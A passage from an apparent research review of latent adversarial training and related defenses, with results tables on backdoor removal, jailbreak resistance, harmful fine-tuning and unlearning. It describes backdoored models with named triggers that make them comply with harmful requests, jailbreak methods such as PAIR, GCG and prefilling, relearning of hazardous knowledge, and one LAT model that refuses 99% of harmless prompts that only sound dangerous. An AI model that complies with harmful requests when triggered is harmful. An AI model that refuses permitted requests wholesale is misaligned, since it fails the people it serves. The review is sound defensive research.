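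A rise in the loss doesn't prove that a trojan has been removed, either. Suppose the model gives each token of the planted reply a probability of 0.99, and training lowers this to 0.6. The average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51. But if the model always outputs the most likely token, it will still produce the whole reply.

### What the random noise isolates

The noise runs used the same clean data as LAT and perturbations of the same size, so comparing the two shows whether searching for a harmful direction helps more than just disturbing the activations. The search clearly helped on images, but noise was sometimes competitive with LAT in the text experiments.

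However, an adversary's edit can do more damage than a random edit of the same size. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random vector of length $\varepsilon$ typically moves only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$ along any given direction. For one token's 4,096 activations and a length of 6, that is about 0.09. An adversary can move the full 6 units in the direction that raises the loss fastest, while noise is as likely to lower the loss slightly as to raise it. LAT might therefore outperform training with noise just because it disturbs the agent more. To rule this out, an experimenter could increase the noise until it raises the loss as much as the adversary does, then compare the trained agents.

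The comparison also doesn't show how LAT removes a trojan. In Jermyn's account, the adversary activates the bad behavior and the update then weakens it, but a strong perturbation might instead make the network forget rarely used behavior faster. Casper and colleagues measured the trojans after training and didn't report whether any perturbation had activated one. Someone repeating the experiment could check whether the perturbed agent ever gives the planted response.

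A run on clean data with no perturbation would also be useful. The three methods don't include one, so we can't tell how much of the forgetting or entrenchment comes from fine-tuning alone.

### Newer models and unknown backdoors

ResNet-50, DeBERTa and Llama-2-7B are old models by the standards of late 2026. The image and classification results are now mostly of historical interest to anyone training a language-model agent. The text-generation results are closer to current practice, but Llama-2-7B is far smaller and less capable than today's leading models, and Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. Their paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 with the same main conclusions. Nobody seems to have published a replication on a larger model.

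Chen and colleagues test part of the idea on three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their adversary needs no target reply, but the developers still specify the failure in advance by pairing harmful requests with refusals, so only the method of provoking it is new. Training uses plain harmful requests, while the tests include automatically optimized jailbreaks, requests in other languages and requests disguised with code. Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals.

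They also tested whether their adversary finds a wider range of failures, by grouping the harmful replies it caused by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0 if every edit produces the same kind of reply, and $\log 4$, or about 1.39, if the replies fall evenly into four groups. Their adversary scored significantly higher than adversaries that aim at a fixed reply. This supports leaving out the target, although an adversary that finds varied failures may still miss the one that matters.

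Other recent work tries to remove unknown backdoors without perturbing activations. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. A control run on clean data left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

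Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly remained after other kinds of backdoors were removed. Casper and colleagues' text-generation trojans also produced fixed sentences. This kind of trojan may be unusually hard to remove, which would make their mixed results on Llama-2 less discouraging.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, in the hope that this will also remove an unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and reports that the unknown triggers then worked only 2.9% to 5.9% of the time on average in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These methods depend on the known and unknown backdoors using similar mechanisms inside the model. LAT does not, so it would be interesting to test both approaches on the same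 backdoors. A developer who uses LAT could also plant a backdoor as a warning sign, because if training strengthens the known backdoor, it may be strengthening unknown ones too.

### Perturbations as a vaccine against later training

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) uses an untargeted adversary to prepare the model for such fine-tuning. The adversary stands in for changes to the model's weights, whereas Casper and colleagues' stands in for unusual inputs.

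Fine-tuning that changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ changes its output on an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. Huang and colleagues call this shift on the original safety examples "harmful embedding drift", though it concerns the outputs of attention layers throughout the model, not just word embeddings. They consider drift the main reason that safety training fails. Their evidence is that drift and the loss on the safety examples begin rising at roughly the same time, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

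Vaccine perturbs every one of these layers during safety training. If $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$, the perturbation is

$$\delta_l = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_{h_l} L}{\sqrt{\sum_k \|\nabla_{h_k} L\|^2}},$$

where $L$ is the loss on a safe answer. All the layers share one L2 budget, and those with larger gradients get more of it. With two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, a budget of 10 gives perturbations of lengths 6 and 8. The agent then learns to give the safe answer despite them. Each update needs two forward and backward passes, so safety training takes about twice as long, but the company does it only once for all its customers.

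Huang and colleagues also made a more informative comparison with random noise, in which they varied the strengths of the noise and the adversary separately. After a simulated attack, they measured accuracy on the customer's task and the harmful score, which is the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a moderation model judges unsafe. At an accuracy of about 94%, the harmful score was 56.4 with random noise and 49.0 with the adversary. Ordinary safety training gave 55.2, so noise this weak did not lower the harmful score. Much stronger noise cut it to 37.2, but accuracy fell to 56.4%. The direction of the perturbation clearly matters in this setting.

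### Retests of Vaccine

Two later papers tested Vaccine alongside their own methods. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) modified it to perturb fewer layers, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared it with another defense, BECON. The table shows harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 customer examples, some of them harmful. "Ordinary" means safety training without an adversary.

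| Harmful examples | Huang and colleagues: ordinary | Vaccine | Liu and colleagues: ordinary | Vaccine | Nguyen and colleagues: ordinary | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 71.9 | 45.7 | 23.9 | 23.6 |

Vaccine helped in all three tests when 5% or 10% of the examples were harmful. At 20%, its advantage was 26 points in one test and almost zero in another. The tests used different safety data and training schedules, and the customers' task in Nguyen and colleagues' test was math problems instead of film reviews. In the original test, even customers with no harmful data received a model that gave unsafe replies to nearly half of the harmful requests, so the safety training that this version of Vaccine protected was rather weak.

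Liu and colleagues found that Vaccine perturbs too many layers. With 10% harmful examples, perturbing roughly the first 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6, compared with 23.8 for perturbing all 32. Their method measures the gradient of the loss on harmful examples at each layer and favors layers where this gradient is large. At each step, it perturbs and trains eight layers and freezes the rest. The method gave a harmful score of 15.0 and cut memory use from 34 to 23 gigabytes. The adversary is still untargeted, but the developer needs 200 examples of harmful replies to choose the layers.

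In a broader test with 20% harmful examples, Nguyen and colleagues tried three models on three customer tasks. Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in six of the nine combinations, including all three with Gemma-2-9B, the largest model. On the news-sorting task, Gemma's harmful score was 39.9 after ordinary training and 51.6 after Vaccine. Nguyen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the original experiment had also found little benefit at 20%. Poor settings may also partly explain the results, since *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a badly chosen perturbation size can make Vaccine fail. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that Vaccine's early gains carry over to newer models.

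BECON reduced the same Gemma score to 4.2. It simulates a harmful training step by changing the weights, then trains the model so that such a step has little effect. Booster, an older defense that works similarly, scored 19.2. Perturbing weights may represent later fine-tuning better than perturbing activations does. However, both methods train on harmful examples, which Vaccine doesn't need.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine with Booster on Llama-2-7B. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the combined version refused two of ten harmful requests, compared with three for Vaccine alone and five for Booster alone, but it scored best on an automated content filter. When they repeated its training with identical settings, it refused four requests instead of two, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. They acknowledge this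 and note that they didn't test a model without any of these defenses.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can attack it more thoroughly than a customer of a fine-tuning service can. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials per attack to find the most damaging settings. They scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly each reply complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack that preserved at least 90% of its performance on a general knowledge and reasoning test. They concluded that current defenses applied during safety training, a family that includes Vaccine, largely fail against an attacker who can keep trying different settings.

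## Experiments with targeted adversaries

Developers often know what kind of failure worries them, even if they don't know which prompt would cause it. A targeted adversary uses this knowledge by searching for the edit that makes a supplied bad reply most likely. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning. For each task, they ran existing fine-tuning methods with and without a latent adversary, so most of the difference between runs should come from the adversary. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

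### Jailbreaks

The training data consisted of harmful requests, each with a compliant reply and a refusal, all written by language models. The baseline, refusal training, trains a model to give the refusal and avoid the compliant reply, with no adversary. The latent version keeps both loss terms but adds an adversary that edits the word embeddings and the activations at four deeper layers to make the compliant reply likely.

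The researchers then tested the models in six ways. The simplest was to make the harmful request directly. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. AutoPrompt and GCG search for strings of tokens that make compliance more likely. The last test combined GCG with a prompt full of examples of compliance.

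The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench grades answers to open-ended questions. An automatic grader judged whether the attacks worked.

| | Original | Refusal training | With untargeted LAT | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
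| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 63.6% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench, out of 1 | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone made PAIR more successful than it had been against the original model. Adding the targeted adversary cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and prefilling's from 13.5% to 6.8%, but also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

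The exact success rates are doubtful. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the replies graded as successful attacks were false positives. They also tried HarmBench's grader, which counted many more successes, with PAIR succeeding 60.3% of the time after refusal training and 9.3% after targeted LAT. Both graders show a large improvement from LAT. The researchers could still get past the defense themselves, for example by framing a dangerous question as history homework.

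The untargeted adversary was optimized only to make the refusal less likely. Averaged over the six tests, attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time against the model trained with this adversary, compared with 6.0% after refusal training alone and 1.8% after targeted LAT. Most of the untargeted version's poor result came from prefilling attacks. This may be because prefilling leaves the model partway through a compliant reply. A targeted adversary pushes the activations toward compliance, so the model is trained to refuse from a similar state. An untargeted adversary can succeed by causing gibberish, which makes the training less relevant to prefilling. The untargeted version reduced general knowledge less, losing only 0.3 points on MMLU.

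### What the deeper layers add

Xhonneux and colleagues perturb only the word embeddings. They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and then attacked them with real text, using GCG, PAIR and a third method. The models became much more robust and remained useful. This result is important for work on continuous perturbations because it shows that training against slightly altered embeddings, which no user can type, can also protect models from attacks in real text.

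Sheshadri and colleagues compared this approach with their own on Llama-2-7B-chat. They also tested R2D2, the HarmBench defense that trains against adversarial text. The table shows the average attack success over the six tests and the number of forward and backward passes relative to refusal training.

| Training | Attack success, main grader | Attack success, HarmBench grader | MMLU | MT-Bench | Passes |
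|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% | 0.633 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 11.2% | 30.4% | 45.6% | 0.632 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 44.1% | 0.569 | 6,558 |
| Embedding adversary | 1.7% | 7.2% | 44.8% | 0.622 | 9 |
| Embedding and deeper adversary | 1.1% | 3.6% | 45.4% | 0.586 | 9 |

The embedding adversary provided most of the protection. By the HarmBench grader's count, it cut average attack success by 23 percentage points, and editing deeper layers as well cut it by another 4, which halved the remaining rate. Most of that further drop came from PAIR, whose success rate fell from 17.7% to 5.0%, while AutoPrompt's didn't change. PAIR changes the meaning and framing of a request as well as its wording, so editing deeper layers might be expected to help against it. By the main grader's count, however, the difference on PAIR was small and well within the variation between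 runs.

Perturbing activations in deeper layers needed no extra passes, because one backward pass gives the gradient at every layer. However, it lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586, though MMLU rose slightly. The experiments did not include an embedding-only run on Llama-3, so we don't know how much of the gain on that model came from the deeper layers.

LAT needed about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many can run in parallel. A developer who has enough compute for refusal training probably has enough for LAT, whereas R2D2 requires much more. Training became unstable when the researchers tried to combine the two methods.

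### Backdoors with unknown triggers

For the backdoor experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models from a competition. The organizers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make each model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger specific to that model. Sheshadri and colleagues worked as if they didn't know the triggers and had only a vague idea of their effects. They trained each model on general pairs of harmless and harmful replies, using DPO with and without a latent adversary.

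The competition's reward model scored the replies for safety, and a higher score means a safer reply. The table shows average scores on prompts with and without the trigger.

| Trigger | With trigger: before | DPO | DPO and LAT | Without trigger: before | DPO | DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | 2.64 | 3.56 | 3.08 |
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 4.39 | 4.33 |
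| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 1.48 | 4.13 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 1.33 | 4.04 | 4.01 |

DPO alone helped some models a little and made the first slightly worse. Adding LAT greatly improved all five. In three of them, replies to triggered prompts were safer than the original model's replies to ordinary prompts.

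LAT greatly weakened these backdoors but did not remove them. After LAT, the average reward was 3.9 without the trigger and 1.9 with it, and the ILoveAppleJuice model had a gap of almost 4 points.

Competitors had also reconstructed approximate versions of the triggers. Including these in the training prompts raised the average triggered reward from −6.3 to −5.0 for DPO and from 1.9 to 2.6 for DPO with LAT, so they helped far less than LAT did. Compared with DPO, LAT lowered MMLU scores by at most 1 point in nine of ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the other.

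Sheshadri and colleagues' results are too narrow to support their suggestion that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a model behaves well until it detects a signal such as a particular year. All five backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and ordinary harmful text is a good target for an adversary looking for that behavior. A sleeper agent might do something that no developer has thought to include in the data, like the trojans in Casper and colleagues' experiment that produced strange fixed sentences.

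### Forgetting, and learning again

In the first unlearning experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to replace the original Harry Potter text with a generic rewrite, with and without an adversary that tries to restore the original. GPT-4 scored how much the model's replies revealed about the books.

The familiarity score started at 0.533. Training without the adversary reduced it to 0.042, and adding the adversary reduced it further to 0.027. The adversary made more difference on prompts designed to bring the knowledge back. With a summary of the series in the prompt, the score was 0.116 without the adversary and 0.039 with it. With questions in Spanish, the scores were 0.038 and 0.012. The extra forgetting also lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

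The researchers then tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from Zephyr-7B. One method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability the model assigns to hazardous text, and the other, RMU, moves the model's activations on such text toward a random vector. After training the models on documents, they tested them with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of hazardous text and recorded its best score.

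| Method | MMLU | Biology | Hacking | Biology, relearned | Hacking, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 62.5% | 43.2% | | |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0% | 37.4% | 30.1% | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 56.6% | 26.9% | 29.6% | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 59.2% | 31.9% | 28.4% | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 58.0% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 43.0% | 31.0% |

LAT made models forget more with both gradient ascent and RMU. It also greatly reduced the damage that gradient ascent did to general knowledge, though Sheshadri and colleagues don't explain why. With RMU, LAT lowered scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions.

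Without LAT, training on the two examples restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance, and with LAT it restored 59.9%. The percentage is lower with LAT because those models had forgotten more before relearning. Scores rose by nearly the same amount on average, 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 points with it. This is clearest in the RMU models, whose hacking scores rose by 6.6 points in both cases. The table therefore doesn't really support Sheshadri and colleagues' reading of the lower percentage as evidence that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning.

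An attacker who fine-tunes a LAT model still ends up with less of the hazardous knowledge, but these results don't show that LAT slows relearning. Points are also an imperfect measure, because the RMU model with LAT was already at chance level, where the test can't detect further forgetting.

### How much credit the adversary deserves

We can estimate how much the adversary contributes to each improvement by comparing the original model, the ordinary training method and the same method with an adversary. The jailbreak rows are scored with the HarmBench grader, and the adversarial version in those rows includes an adversary acting on the embeddings as well as one acting on deeper layers.

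| Task | Original | Ordinary method | With adversary | Adversary's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, average triggered reward | −9.3 | −6.3 | 1.9 | 73% |
| Jailbreaks, Llama-2 | 43.0% | 30.4% | 3.6% | 68% |
| Jailbreaks, Llama-3 | 42.7% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 37% |
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 26.9% | 29% |
| Biology, RMU | 62.5% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 18% |
| Harry Potter familiarity | 0.533 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 3% |

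The adversary helps most on backdoors, where ordinary training is least likely to elicit the failure. DPO on untriggered prompts doesn't make the model behave as it does under the trigger, so the updates may barely change that behavior. In unlearning, the text to be forgotten is already in the training data, so ordinary training can achieve most of the forgetting. This pattern fits Jermyn's argument that an adversary inside the network is useful when nobody can construct the input that causes the failure.

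These shares are rough because they count everything the ordinary method can achieve alone as its contribution, although the last part of an improvement may be the hardest. For example, the adversary removed only 3% of the total familiarity with Harry Potter, but this was about a third of what remained after the ordinary method.

The jailbreak comparison also gives LAT nine times as many passes as refusal training, so it doesn't show whether using that computation to train on more refusal data would help as much. Extra computation is unlikely to explain all of LAT's improvement, since untargeted LAT used the same number of passes as targeted LAT and did worse than refusal training on average.

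Sheshadri and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the choice of dataset, layers and budget, and that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations was important for keeping training stable. They say their results support, but do not yet confirm, the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behavior.

### Sixty-six personality statements

Merzouk and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I take advantage of others" and "I shirk my duties", and trained the model to disagree with them despite the adversary. None of the statements is a dangerous request, and the training uses no clean loss. For comparison, they also ran standard LAT, which used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 benign ones.

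On Qwen3-8B, 30 training steps reduced the success rates of direct harmful requests and five jailbreak methods to zero or close to it, with little loss on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness. Training took minutes on one GPU. On Llama-3-8B, standard LAT was slightly better against some attacks. The comparison on Qwen is somewhat unfavorable to LAT, because Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT training when the model's general performance began to fall, which left the model less robust than it could have been.

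They also tested the Qwen models on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, chosen because widely used models tend to refuse them. The original model refused 53%, the personality-trained model 66% and the LAT model 99%. This is a serious drawback, because a model that refuses nearly everything in a sensitive area would be of little use to a nurse or a security researcher. Sheshadri and colleagues' easier test on Llama-3 would not have revealed the problem, since their model answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

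The results on Mistral-7B, a model with much weaker safety training, are harder to interpret. After eight steps, direct harmful requests still worked 33% of the time, down from 79%, but GCG worked only 3% of the time, down from 78%, so using the attack lowered an attacker's chance of success. The training may have made the model refuse or fail on prompts that look strange, with less effect on harmful requests in plain language. The model's score at predicting the last word of a passage also fell from 68% to 59%, though MMLU stayed at 61%.

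It isn't clear how much the content of the statements matters. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models with the answers shuffled, with irrelevant traits, and with the answers reversed so that the model learned to agree with the bad statements. Attack success eventually fell to a low level in all of these versions, but so did general performance, so evidently a low attack success rate can come from damaging a model. When attack success had fallen to 5%, however, the model trained on the chosen statements kept at least 19% more of its score on a short version of MMLU than any other variant, which is better evidence for those statements.

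A run on the same 66 statements with no adversary would have helped to show what the adversary contributes. Attack success fell as the adversary's budget grew from small values, which is some indirect evidence that the adversary matters. The model might instead have learned to refuse from a sentence in the training instructions that permitted refusal, but direct requests still succeeded only 4% of the time after the researchers removed that sentence and retrained the model.

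### LAT as a baseline

Assogba and colleagues compared LAT with CC-Delta, their own defense, which needs no fine-tuning. CC-Delta uses a sparse autoencoder, which converts a layer's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran harmful requests alone and inside jailbreak templates, and found the features that the templates changed most consistently. When the model is in use, CC-Delta shifts those features back.

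Both defenses were tested on four models against 13 jailbreak methods. LAT reached a higher level of safety than CC-Delta on three of the models. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but CC-Delta preserved markedly more utility. CC-Delta also lets a developer adjust the balance between safety and utility after training, whereas a LAT model's balance is fixed.

Each method had an advantage in this comparison. LAT had about twice as much training data, but CC-Delta learned from five of the jailbreak templates that appeared in the tests. LAT followed the original recipe, which trains on harmful requests without such templates, so its high safety scores are more impressive.

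LAT may have done poorly on Llama-3.1 because it harms instruction following or fluency, which the utility score here also covers. Such harm might not show up on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where LAT lowered the similar Llama-3's score by only 2.6 points in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. Assogba and colleagues found that models generally became worse at following instructions as CC-Delta made them safer. This makes some sense, because many jailbreaks work by giving the model elaborate instructions.

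### Keeping private details private

Duddu and He used targeted LAT for a different purpose. They run a language model inside secure hardware so that several parties can ask questions about private data without revealing it to each other or to the server's owner. For example, a doctor might ask whether the symptoms in a patient's record suggest angina. The hardware hides the record, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating the record in its answer.

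LAT trains the model to withhold such details, but it addresses only verbatim leaks. A model that has learned not to output "54-year-old smoker" could still describe a patient in their fifties who smokes. Duddu and He therefore add a monitor that checks each answer and rewrites any that seem to reveal something private.

They report negligible leakage, even when attackers adapt to the defense, and a loss of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks. The combination looks useful in practice, but the leakage figure is for the complete system, so it measures the effect of the monitor as well as LAT. The loss on other tasks may matter more here than in a chatbot, because the system's whole purpose is to answer accurately.

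### Cheaper adversaries

Using language models as text classifiers, He and colleagues tried to reduce the computation LAT requires. With two labels, an adversary that pushes the agent away from the right answer also pushes it toward the wrong one, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

They made two changes. First, they froze the model and trained only a small module that corrects the last tokens' hidden activations along a few chosen directions. Second, they ran the adversary's search on a smaller copy of the model that lacked a quarter of the feed-forward neurons, then applied the resulting perturbations to the full model.

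The table shows how often two attacks fooled classifiers of film reviews. Both attacks add tokens to the end of the review, but one picks them at random and the other uses GCG's search.

| Model and attack | No defense | LAT | Embedding adversary | Cheaper LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 93% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | 97% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, random | 98% | 6% | 3% | 38% |
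| Qwen-2.5-3B, GCG | 99% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B, random | 73% | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B, GCG | 97% | 14% | 19% | 33% |

Ordinary LAT performed best in every row but one. Its advantage over the embedding adversary may not come entirely from depth, because the LAT runs updated all the model's parameters while the embedding runs updated less than 1% of them. LAT lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 1 to 5 points.

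The more efficient version used 29.6% less computation per step on average and 57% to 74% less memory than ordinary LAT. He and colleagues call the loss of robustness moderate, but attacks succeeded more than twice as often as against ordinary LAT in every row. Training with the embedding adversary also produced more robust models than the efficient version in five of the six rows, though it needed more computation. Saving memory is probably the best reason to use the efficient version, since it could let someone train a model that otherwise wouldn't fit on their hardware.

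The smaller copy of the model also provides a test of whether the adversary's search matters. On Pythia, He and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons in different ways while keeping the training data and loss the same. When they kept the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, GCG fooled the trained classifier 33% of the time. When they chose the neurons at random, GCG succeeded 95% of the time, almost as often as with no defense.

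## What lowering the perturbed loss rewards

Developers use LAT to keep agents safe in situations nobody foresaw. The gradient rewards any parameter change that lowers the loss under the perturbations the adversary found. The agent can lower this loss by becoming safer, but also by making perturbations affect it less or by learning to offset them. The loss is also only a proxy for bad behavior, so even a perfect search for perturbations that raise it may miss important failures.

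### A high loss without an error

A classifier makes an error when a wrong label gets the highest score. An error either happens or doesn't, so it has no useful gradient, and training uses the usual logarithmic loss instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution suits the agent but not the adversary. If we count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, a suitably scaled loss is never below the error, so lowering the loss limits errors. But the adversary raises the loss, and a high loss doesn't guarantee an error.

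Their example works with any large number of labels. Suppose there are 1,000, and the adversary can choose between two perturbations.

| | Right label | Strongest wrong label | Loss | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 6.81 | No |
| Perturbation B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

An adversary that maximizes the loss picks A, which leaves the classifier correct but with low confidence, instead of B, which would have caused an error. The agent then trains on A.

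With only two labels, the loss exceeds 0.69 exactly when the classifier is wrong, so the perturbation with the highest loss causes an error if any permitted perturbation does. The injury classifier of Casper and colleagues and the agree-or-disagree statements of Merzouk and colleagues therefore avoid the problem, but Casper and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, which has 1,000 labels, does not. The problem is worse for language models, because an untargeted adversary can raise the loss on a refusal by making the model produce gibberish.

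In Robey and colleagues' remedy, the adversary and the agent have different objectives. The adversary maximizes the margin, which is a wrong label's score minus the right label's score, so a positive margin means an error. In the example, the largest margin is about −0.10 under A and +0.04 under B, so this adversary picks B. It runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The agent then lowers the ordinary loss at that perturbation.

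The test used CIFAR-10 images with perturbed pixels. A network trained with ten-step PGD classified 46.7% of attacked images correctly at its best checkpoint but only 39.9% by the end of training. The network trained with the new adversary got 45.7% at its best and 45.4% at the end. The new adversary therefore adds almost no robustness for someone who stops training at the best checkpoint. The PGD network also declined much less under a stronger attack, from 44.4% to 42.6%.

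The remedy is hard to transfer to language models, because the adversary can't search separately for every wrong reply. The adversary of Assogba and colleagues already maximizes something like a margin between one harmful reply and one refusal. But a classifier always outputs the label with the highest score, whereas a language model may output neither of these replies, so a positive margin shows only that the harmful reply is more likely than the refusal. Danskin's theorem also no longer applies with this remedy, because the adversary doesn't maximize the loss that the agent minimizes.

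### Larger activations

An agent can weaken a fixed budget by enlarging its activations, as the networks of Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014.

The two-parameter agent shows how much there is to gain. Its output is $v(w+\delta)$, its target is 1 and its budget is 0.5. As long as $vw = 1$, the clean output is exactly right and the worst-case loss is

$$(0.5\,v)^2 = \frac{0.25}{w^2}.$$

Raising $w$ from 1 to 10 and cutting $v$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.0025, but the agent still computes the same thing, in larger units. Gradient updates also move the weights in this direction. When two perturbations tied in the earlier example, the update that lowered both losses raised $w$ and lowered $v$.

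Neither a clean loss nor a KL penalty can prevent this, because the clean outputs stay the same. A penalty on changes to the activations themselves would help, like the one the unlearning method RMU already applies to ordinary text.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, anticipated the problem for word embeddings. A model could make the perturbations insignificant just by learning embeddings with a very large norm. They therefore normalized the embeddings before perturbing them:

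$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}.$$

The mean and variance are taken over the whole vocabulary, with each word weighted by how often it appears in the training data. Multiplying every embedding by ten now leaves the normalized values unchanged, because the standard deviation also grows tenfold. But the formula fixes only the average size. A word that makes up one in 10,000 of the training words can still have normalized values of nearly 100, so the model could in principle protect a few rare words by making their embeddings large.

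Miyato and colleagues wanted to classify ordinary text more accurately, not to defend against attacks. A version of their method that doesn't need labels cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

*DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced the language model Casper and colleagues later used as a text classifier, also normalizes embeddings before perturbing them, but does so to stabilize training. The size of embeddings varies between words and between models, more so in models with billions of parameters, and this variation makes adversarial training unstable. Normalizing substantially improved results, especially in larger models. This supports normalization as a practical step, but it isn't evidence that the models had been inflating their embeddings.

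Deeper layers need a different fix. In most language models, each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before reading it. LAT usually adds its perturbation before this rescaling, so training can still weaken the perturbation by making the residual stream larger. If the stream at some token has a length of 60, a perturbation of 6 is a tenth of it. If training raises the length to 600, the same perturbation is a hundredth, and it has little effect on the next layer after rescaling. This growth has a drawback, since later layers add their own outputs to the stream and would have to produce larger ones to have the same effect. Perturbing the rescaled copy that a layer reads would remove the incentive to enlarge the stream.

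An experimenter can check for growth by recording the average length of the residual stream vectors at each edited layer before and after training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports how the variation in a LAT-trained model's activations divides among directions, but these shares may not reveal growth, because they stay the same if every activation doubles.

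Growth in the activations would waste training, but it wouldn't produce false results on real prompts. If all the activations at a layer become ten times larger, so do the differences between activations for different prompts, and a jailbreak written in text affects the agent as much as before. The drop in jailbreak success that Sheshadri and colleagues found must therefore have another cause.

### Edits the agent can predict

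An agent can learn to cancel a predictable edit. If the adversary always subtracts 0.5 from an activation, the agent can learn to produce an activation that is 0.5 too high. Its perturbed loss is then zero, but its output is wrong when the activation is not edited.

Preventative steering uses this on purpose. It targets emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. The method finds an "evil" vector by averaging the model's activations under an instruction to be evil and subtracting the average under an instruction to be helpful. It then adds a fixed multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer during fine-tuning, but not afterward.

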